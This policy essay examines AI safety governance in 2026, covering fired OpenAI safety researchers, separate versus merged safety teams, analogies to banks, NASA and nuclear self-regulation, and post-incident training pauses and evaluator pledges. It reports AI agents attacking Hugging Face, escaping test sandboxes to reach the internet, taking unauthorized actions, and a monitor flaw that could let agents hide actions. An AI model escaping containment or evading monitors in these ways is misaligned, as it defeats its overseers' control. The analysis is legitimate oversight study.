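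Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in autumn 2026 had objected to possible new model designs that could speed up progress but make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Merging has an advantage here, because developers choose a design long before a release test and only people close to the research can object in time. But the three had no power over the choice, and one of them wrote in a post, reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. The three then wrote to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which is outside the management that dismissed them. OpenAI denies that their safety concerns had anything to do with the firings.

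### What other developers did

Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team in March 2023, as part of 10,000 job cuts. The journalists Zoë Schiffer and Casey Newton reported that the team had shrunk from about thirty members in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022. In a recording of a meeting about that reorganisation, an executive told staff that the company's leaders were pressing hard to get OpenAI's newest models to customers quickly.

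This was almost the reverse of the merger Ball recommends, because Microsoft cut the staff who were closer to its products. The ethics and society team had helped product designers apply the company's principles, while the Office of Responsible AI, which Microsoft kept, is a central body that writes company rules and reviews sensitive uses. The Office dates from 2019 and was still operating in 2025, a rare example of a separate unit that lasted. Microsoft also reported in 2024 that the number of people working on responsible AI had grown from 350 to more than 400. Neither the Office's survival nor this growth shows how often it has stopped a product.

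Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. Most of the staff moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others joined the group that runs its AI infrastructure. Meta said the staff would continue to work on preventing harm. This was the kind of merger Ball describes, and he cites it together with similar changes at Google. But no published study compares Meta's products before and after the merger.

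Google DeepMind's separate AGI safety research team reported in 2024 that it had grown by more than a third in the previous year and by more than a third again since. Like Superalignment, it was mainly a research group. Its growth shows that competition does not force every developer to disperse its safety researchers, but it provides little evidence about how well a separate team can restrain a product group.

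### Risk officers in banks

Banks provide better statistical evidence because many had risk officers before the 2008 financial crisis, those officers differed in power, and the crisis hit all the banks at about the same time.

Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli published the best-known study in 2013. They built an index of how strong and independent risk management was at more than 70 of the largest listed American bank holding companies. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether that person was a senior executive and among the five best paid, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also covered how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. Pay is a measure of independence because it indicates whether traders had to take the risk officer seriously.

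Banks with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans, better profits and better share returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk in the next.

Cautious banks may have been more likely to appoint powerful risk officers, in which case caution explains both the appointments and the smaller losses. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of any constant differences in culture. But a bank whose directors become more cautious might strengthen its risk officer and cut its risky lending in the same year.

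In a study of American banks by Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012), banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and profits in the financial crisis than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. Having a chief risk officer made no clear difference by itself.

Having one may even do harm. Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin studied 157 large banks over the same period and reported in 2017 that banks which appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, risky kinds of derivatives. One of their explanations is that managers policed themselves less once somebody else had the job of controlling risk. This is close to what Ball fears, and the study is better evidence for it than his own examples.

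The three studies are compatible if a risk officer with high standing and access to the board reduces risk, while one without them mainly reassures everybody else. An AI developer that followed this evidence would worry less about where its testers sit in the organisation and more about whether the head of testing can go to the board without the chief executive's permission. The analogy between banks and AI developers is limited because banks can measure many of their risks in dollars, while a threshold for biological risk has no market price.

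### NASA after Columbia

David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for twelve OpenAI launches, also thinks AI companies should learn from older industries. After he left in autumn 2026, he called for the kind of redundancy used in nuclear power and aviation, so that one mistake cannot cause a disaster, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. But he blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A separate safety team adds redundancy, but Ball would reply that it can also weaken the culture.

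Ball supports his reply with the example of NASA, where he says safety teams warned about the faults that destroyed Challenger and Columbia, and managers ignored the warnings partly because they treated safety as a separate formality. But the official investigations found that engineers, not safety staff, opposed the Challenger launch, and that nobody thought to invite a safety representative to the decisive conference call. In 2003 it was again engineers who asked for pictures of Columbia's damaged wing in orbit, and managers refused. Safety staff attended the meetings about the damage but did not challenge the conclusions. The shuttle programme also paid for much of the safety work that was supposed to check it.

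The Columbia Accident Investigation Board therefore recommended more separation. It wanted an independent authority to be responsible for the shuttle's technical requirements and to be the only body that could grant waivers, which allowed a shuttle to fly without meeting a requirement. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Under this arrangement, the booster manager who waived his own launch constraint six times before the Challenger accident would have needed the authority's approval each time.

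One of the board's models was SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which began after the Thresher sank with 129 people in 1963. The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule may choose only among options that a separate technical authority accepts. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost sixteen submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, the Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified. This is the best example of a separate safety function that lasted, although better steel and welding may explain part of the improvement. The Navy also knows what a hull must withstand far more precisely than any AI developer knows what its model must withstand.

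NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to selected specialists outside the shuttle programme. In 2006 it moved the authority to senior engineers at the centres where the work took place. These engineers still did not report to programme managers or depend on them for funding, and they could take a disagreement as far as the head of NASA. Moving the experts closer to the work without putting them under programme managers met part of Ball's objection.

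Its first serious test came that summer, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam could still break off from parts of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, the head of NASA, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could wait on the International Space Station for rescue. The two officials did not appeal, and Discovery returned safely. The new structure made Griffin take responsibility for overruling a recorded objection, which nobody at the top of NASA had had to do in 1986.

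The shuttle flew 22 times after the Columbia accident without another fatal accident. This is weak evidence that safety improved, because at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights would have been about 68%.

### What would settle the question

To compare separate and merged safety teams at AI developers, researchers would need to know who could stop a release, how often they did, and what happened next. At OpenAI, the company's leaders and the board's Safety and Security Committee hold that power, so the Preparedness team could not stop a release even when it was clearly separate. OpenAI has not published how often the committee or the internal Safety Advisory Group has objected to a release.

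A count of refusals alone would be misleading. Suppose Larkfield prepares twenty models under each arrangement. The separate team objects to six, but managers overrule it on four, and three of the released models cause serious incidents. The merged testers object to only one model and stop it, and one of the released models causes a serious incident. Merging looks safer although it stopped fewer releases, perhaps because testers who worked with the engineers got faults fixed before anyone had to object. But the lower incident count could also mean that the merged testers' models were less capable, or that Larkfield had stopped looking for incidents.

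A developer could rule out the first of these alternatives with an experiment. Larkfield releases 26 updates a year, and it could randomly assign half to a separate team and half to testers within the product group. Outside attackers who did not know which group had tested each update would spend equal time on each one. If the separately tested updates had fewer serious faults, or the same number with shorter delays, that would be evidence for separation. Larkfield could also vary who makes the final decision, which the bank studies suggest matters more.

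Catastrophes are too rare for such a count, so researchers would have to examine near misses. The attack on Hugging Face is an obvious place to start, because the Preparedness team still existed when it happened. OpenAI could disclose whether anyone on the team or any engineer outside it had warned that the test environment was unsafe, who received any warning, and whether that person had the authority to stop the test.

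## What has made voluntary promises hold

The Navy's submarine authority could refuse to certify a submarine, with the government's full backing. Most AI safety promises have no such backing. A voluntary promise may still hold if breaking it brings a penalty, other companies insist on it, outsiders check that it is kept, or a recent accident has frightened the people who made it.

### Scores for the promises of 2023 and 2024

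In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, including to test their models for dangerous abilities, protect the models' weights and report publicly on what the models could do. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no questions based on the eight promises, using what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero on it.

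These scores measure disclosure. A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it gets zero, and it may have a good reason for silence, since describing its security would also help thieves. Only one of the eight promises was to publish anything. Wang and colleagues also note that some signatories largely do not develop models, so a promise about weights hardly applies to them. The 17% therefore doesn't show how well the companies guard their weights, but it does mean that the public mostly had no way to find out. The scores also don't show whether a promise changed anything, because a company may have been testing its models anyway.

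The six highest-scoring companies, each with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. Pressure from fellow members could explain their scores, but so could the extra time they had because they signed in the first round. They also include some of the richest companies in the world, with plenty of staff to write reports. The White House set up no system to monitor compliance.

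The Seoul commitments of 2024 were easier to check, because companies promised to publish a safety framework by a set date. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, ten months after the deadline, but six signatories had not. That looks better than 53%, although the two figures measure different things. A company could meet the deadline with a thin document, and Stelling and colleagues' median score of 18% suggests that several did. The commitments contained no penalty for failing to publish.

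### Two industries after a disaster

Other industries have tried for much longer to hold their members to voluntary promises. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Before the end of the decade, the American chemical manufacturers' association adopted a programme called Responsible Care, and every member had to accept its codes on pollution, plant safety and dealings with neighbours. In the early years, no outsider checked whether members followed the codes, and the association had no explicit penalties for those that didn't.

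In a 2000 study, Andrew King and Michael Lenox followed several thousand American chemical plants from 1987 to 1996 and compared each plant's toxic emissions with those expected for its size and type. Members of Responsible Care did not improve faster than other companies, and by some of their estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that an industry can hardly regulate itself without explicit sanctions, because companies can benefit from the programme's reputation while leaving the effort to others.

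Members might have improved slowly for reasons unrelated to membership, such as older equipment. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to rule this out in a 2013 study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. They used the characteristics of a company's other plants to predict whether it would join, then compared plants whose companies were more and less likely to be members based on that prediction. Membership raised a plant's pollution, weighted by toxicity, by 15.9% on average. Pollution in the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so members lost roughly four years of progress. The method works only if a company's other plants influence a plant's emissions through membership alone, which nobody can fully verify. But two studies with different methods found no sign that the programme reduced pollution.

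In a companion paper, the same two economists found that Responsible Care cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. One explanation is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas smoke affects people living nearby. If that is right, AI developers will keep promises about dangers to themselves more reliably than promises about dangers to the public. Promises to protect model weights should then be among the most likely to be kept, because the weights are a developer's most valuable property.

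The nuclear industry built a stronger system. In December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island, American companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Joseph Rees interviewed its staff and members and studied its documents for his book about it, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could close all of them.

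The institute sends teams, including experienced staff from other companies, to inspect each plant for about two weeks and grade it. The chief executives learn one another's grades at an annual meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face peers whose businesses the plant endangers. The industry's mutual insurer made membership a condition of cover. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government regulator, backed both pressures with its power to shut a plant.

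The institute had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. The institute's president then wrote to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, that its management had not changed its basic approach, and the company's chairman and president both left. The institute's peer pressure succeeded only after the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

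Emergency shutdowns per reactor fell from more than seven a year in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. But Rees had no comparison group, and the government tightened its own rules over the same period, so nobody can say how much of the improvement the institute caused.

An insurer could change Larkfield's decision in the earlier example. Waiting would cost Larkfield $400 million and releasing the unready model would cost it $150 million in damage to its reputation, so it would release. If its insurer would respond to the release by cancelling its cover, and Larkfield would then lose another $300 million of business from customers who require insurance, releasing would cost $450 million and Larkfield would wait.

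AI developers share some of the nuclear operators' predicament. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Federal Trade Commission's investigation covered several leading AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But American electricity companies in 1979 were mostly regional monopolies, so they lost no customers by showing another company's engineers around the control room. An AI developer that did the same might lose customers. This supports part of the competition view, since the best example of peer pressure comes from an industry whose companies hardly competed.

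### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside check is unreliable when the checker has little reason to be honest. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published in 2013. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have an outside firm audit their pollution each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations could expect to lose clients.

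The researchers worked with the state regulator and 473 plants for two years. About half the plants kept the usual system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team remeasure some of the chimneys without warning. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to pass a reading that was over the limit. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new one, so their incentives mattered more than their character. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

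The researchers changed several rules at once, so the experiment cannot show which change had the largest effect. The regulator could also close a plant, so an honest report had consequences. An honest audit of an AI developer might achieve less if nobody had the authority to act on it. The auditors in Gujarat measured smoke against a legal limit, while evaluators of AI models often first have to decide what to measure.

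### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work in the summer of 2026 after finding that their models had got into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI reports in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it responded to the Hugging Face attack in July by first stopping its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run remained on hold.

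The two-week pause gave OpenAI time to strengthen its test environments and extend its monitoring. Before starting the largest run, the company wanted further evidence that its models behaved as intended. Fortune (2026) reported that smaller training runs and work on customer products had continued throughout.

OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. This time it halted reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that before restarting on 1 October, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its restricted environments. The agents reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which the company then repaired. It also tightened its network.

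OpenAI alone decided when it had done enough to resume training. It announced the restart only on 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and the research group Redwood Research had published weaknesses they found in their own review of OpenAI's systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified the fixes.

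OpenAI also held back GPT‑6.1 Astra in late September because the model did not stay well enough within what users had authorised. It released a successor, GPT‑6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) put the gap at nearly two months and noted that the new model arrived days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. OpenAI had postponed its own listing until the following year.

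After Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July, it suspended outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own tests, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported. Most of the training restarted with a new automatic monitor in place. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, staff still had to inspect some high-risk training environments by hand as of 31 August. Reuters reported that the outside tests had resumed, but Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic had not specified when they would.

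Anthropic had reasons besides accidents to spend more on safety. Gizmodo reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work from early April, almost four months before it disclosed any of these incidents.

### What the pauses mean for the rival explanations

Competition does not always keep companies from pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI, its "bitter rival" (Nolan, 2026), each paused without waiting for a promise from the other. OpenAI wrote that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

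A milder version of the competition view still fits the evidence fairly well. The pauses with a known length lasted days or weeks, and all of them covered only part of the work. OpenAI could keep selling the existing version of Astra while it improved the next. Both companies had incidents in the same summer, so each had less to lose to the other by stopping. None of these pauses resembles the multi-year pause that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require. The two companies' conduct in 2026 shows that they will accept a short delay, but it is poor evidence of whether they would accept a long one.

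It is also unclear how much promises contributed to either company's caution. OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a model at the Critical level, so in being cautious with Astra it was at least partly keeping a promise. But Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally in February and still paused in the summer, so an accident can evidently make a company hold back even without a promise, which many promises have failed to do.

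An accident at a rival may not keep a company cautious for long. Suppose Larkfield's managers think there is a 1% chance that their test agents will escape this year, which would cost $1 billion. The expected loss is $10 million, so they won't accept a $60 million pause to prevent it. When a rival's agents escape, they raise their estimate to 10%, the expected loss rises to $100 million, and they pause. After a quiet year, their estimate has fallen to 4% and the expected loss to $40 million, so they would not pause again, even though nobody has become careless or broken a promise. A 2015 study of drug companies by Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler found a similar pattern. The companies focused on safety after serious errors, then drifted back towards developing new products.

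OpenAI paused a second time about two months after the Hugging Face attack, in response to a much smaller incident. This suggests that it had not quickly returned to old habits, although two months is a short time. A better test would be whether it would pause for an equally small incident after a year without a serious one.

Threat rigidity predicts that frightened organisations fall back on familiar responses. Stopping training was unfamiliar to both companies, and a defensive organisation would not normally invite METR and Redwood to investigate it. Some of their other actions fit the theory better. Anthropic wrote that hardening its defences took precedence over other work, including research, "where necessary". Attention certainly narrowed, but the danger was real and recent, so the narrower focus may have been right. To judge this, outsiders would need to know what both companies neglected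 meanwhile, for example whether tests for biological risks fell behind.

### The pledges of September 2026

The accidents also led to new promises. On 12 September Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators "employee-like access" too. On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an independent outside auditor and a review by a board committee.

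| Promise | State on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: evaluators with access much like an employee's | Begun with METR by 15 October; other evaluators have less access |
| OpenAI: the same | Four outside assessors announced on 16 November, with narrower access |
| Accord: internal team and external auditor | Due by 31 December |
| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls, and a board committee's review | Due by 31 January 2027 |

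Anthropic has come closest to doing what it said it would. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material.

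METR got these terms after a dispute. Reuters had reported days earlier that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August Risk Report and needs the company's approval to publish.

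OpenAI's programme is more limited. The company chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study how AI models behave or work internally. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside the company, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit. Apollo's team will look for signs that models try to undermine the people who control them, both during and after training. Apollo had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the finished model just before release could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. Apollo gains work if companies accept this argument, but the timing of the incident supports it.

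Critics object mainly to the rules about talking to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any serious conversation. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm it. These rules make it hard for employees to speak privately with an assessor when they have a concern, which is when an outsider would be most useful.

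OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord but falls short of Altman's pledge. He still welcomes it and praises the choice of assessors. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI had fired, called the pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. By the definitions used for other initiatives, OpenAI has weakened this promise, unless later phases restore what is missing.

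Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own evaluators, so both programmes, unlike the Gujarat experiment, leave the most important choice with the company under examination. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two already run a joint business group. (Tom's Guide describes the much-quoted $1 billion as the minimum that each company expects to invest in AI safety over five years, not as a fee.) A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody should assess a developer with which they have other significant business. Anthropic has also discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money. METR could afford this because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. Neither programme has an equivalent of Gujarat's surprise second measurement, though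 having two evaluators examine the same training run independently would come close.

The accord is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). It had no published timetable until officials met the signatories on 3 December and agreed the dates in the table. That improves on 2023, when nobody followed up. But CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports some noncommittal wording, such as that companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet by the end of January.

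President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it imposes no fine on a company that misses a date. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that, when the companies signed, the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Penalties may come sooner under American consumer law, which forbids companies to deceive the public. Breaking a promise can count as deception, and the Federal Trade Commission is looking for deceptive practices in its investigation. In November California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general described as some 80 incidents of lost control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If the state wins, breaking a safety promise could cost a developer far more than the $1 million in Senate Bill 53.
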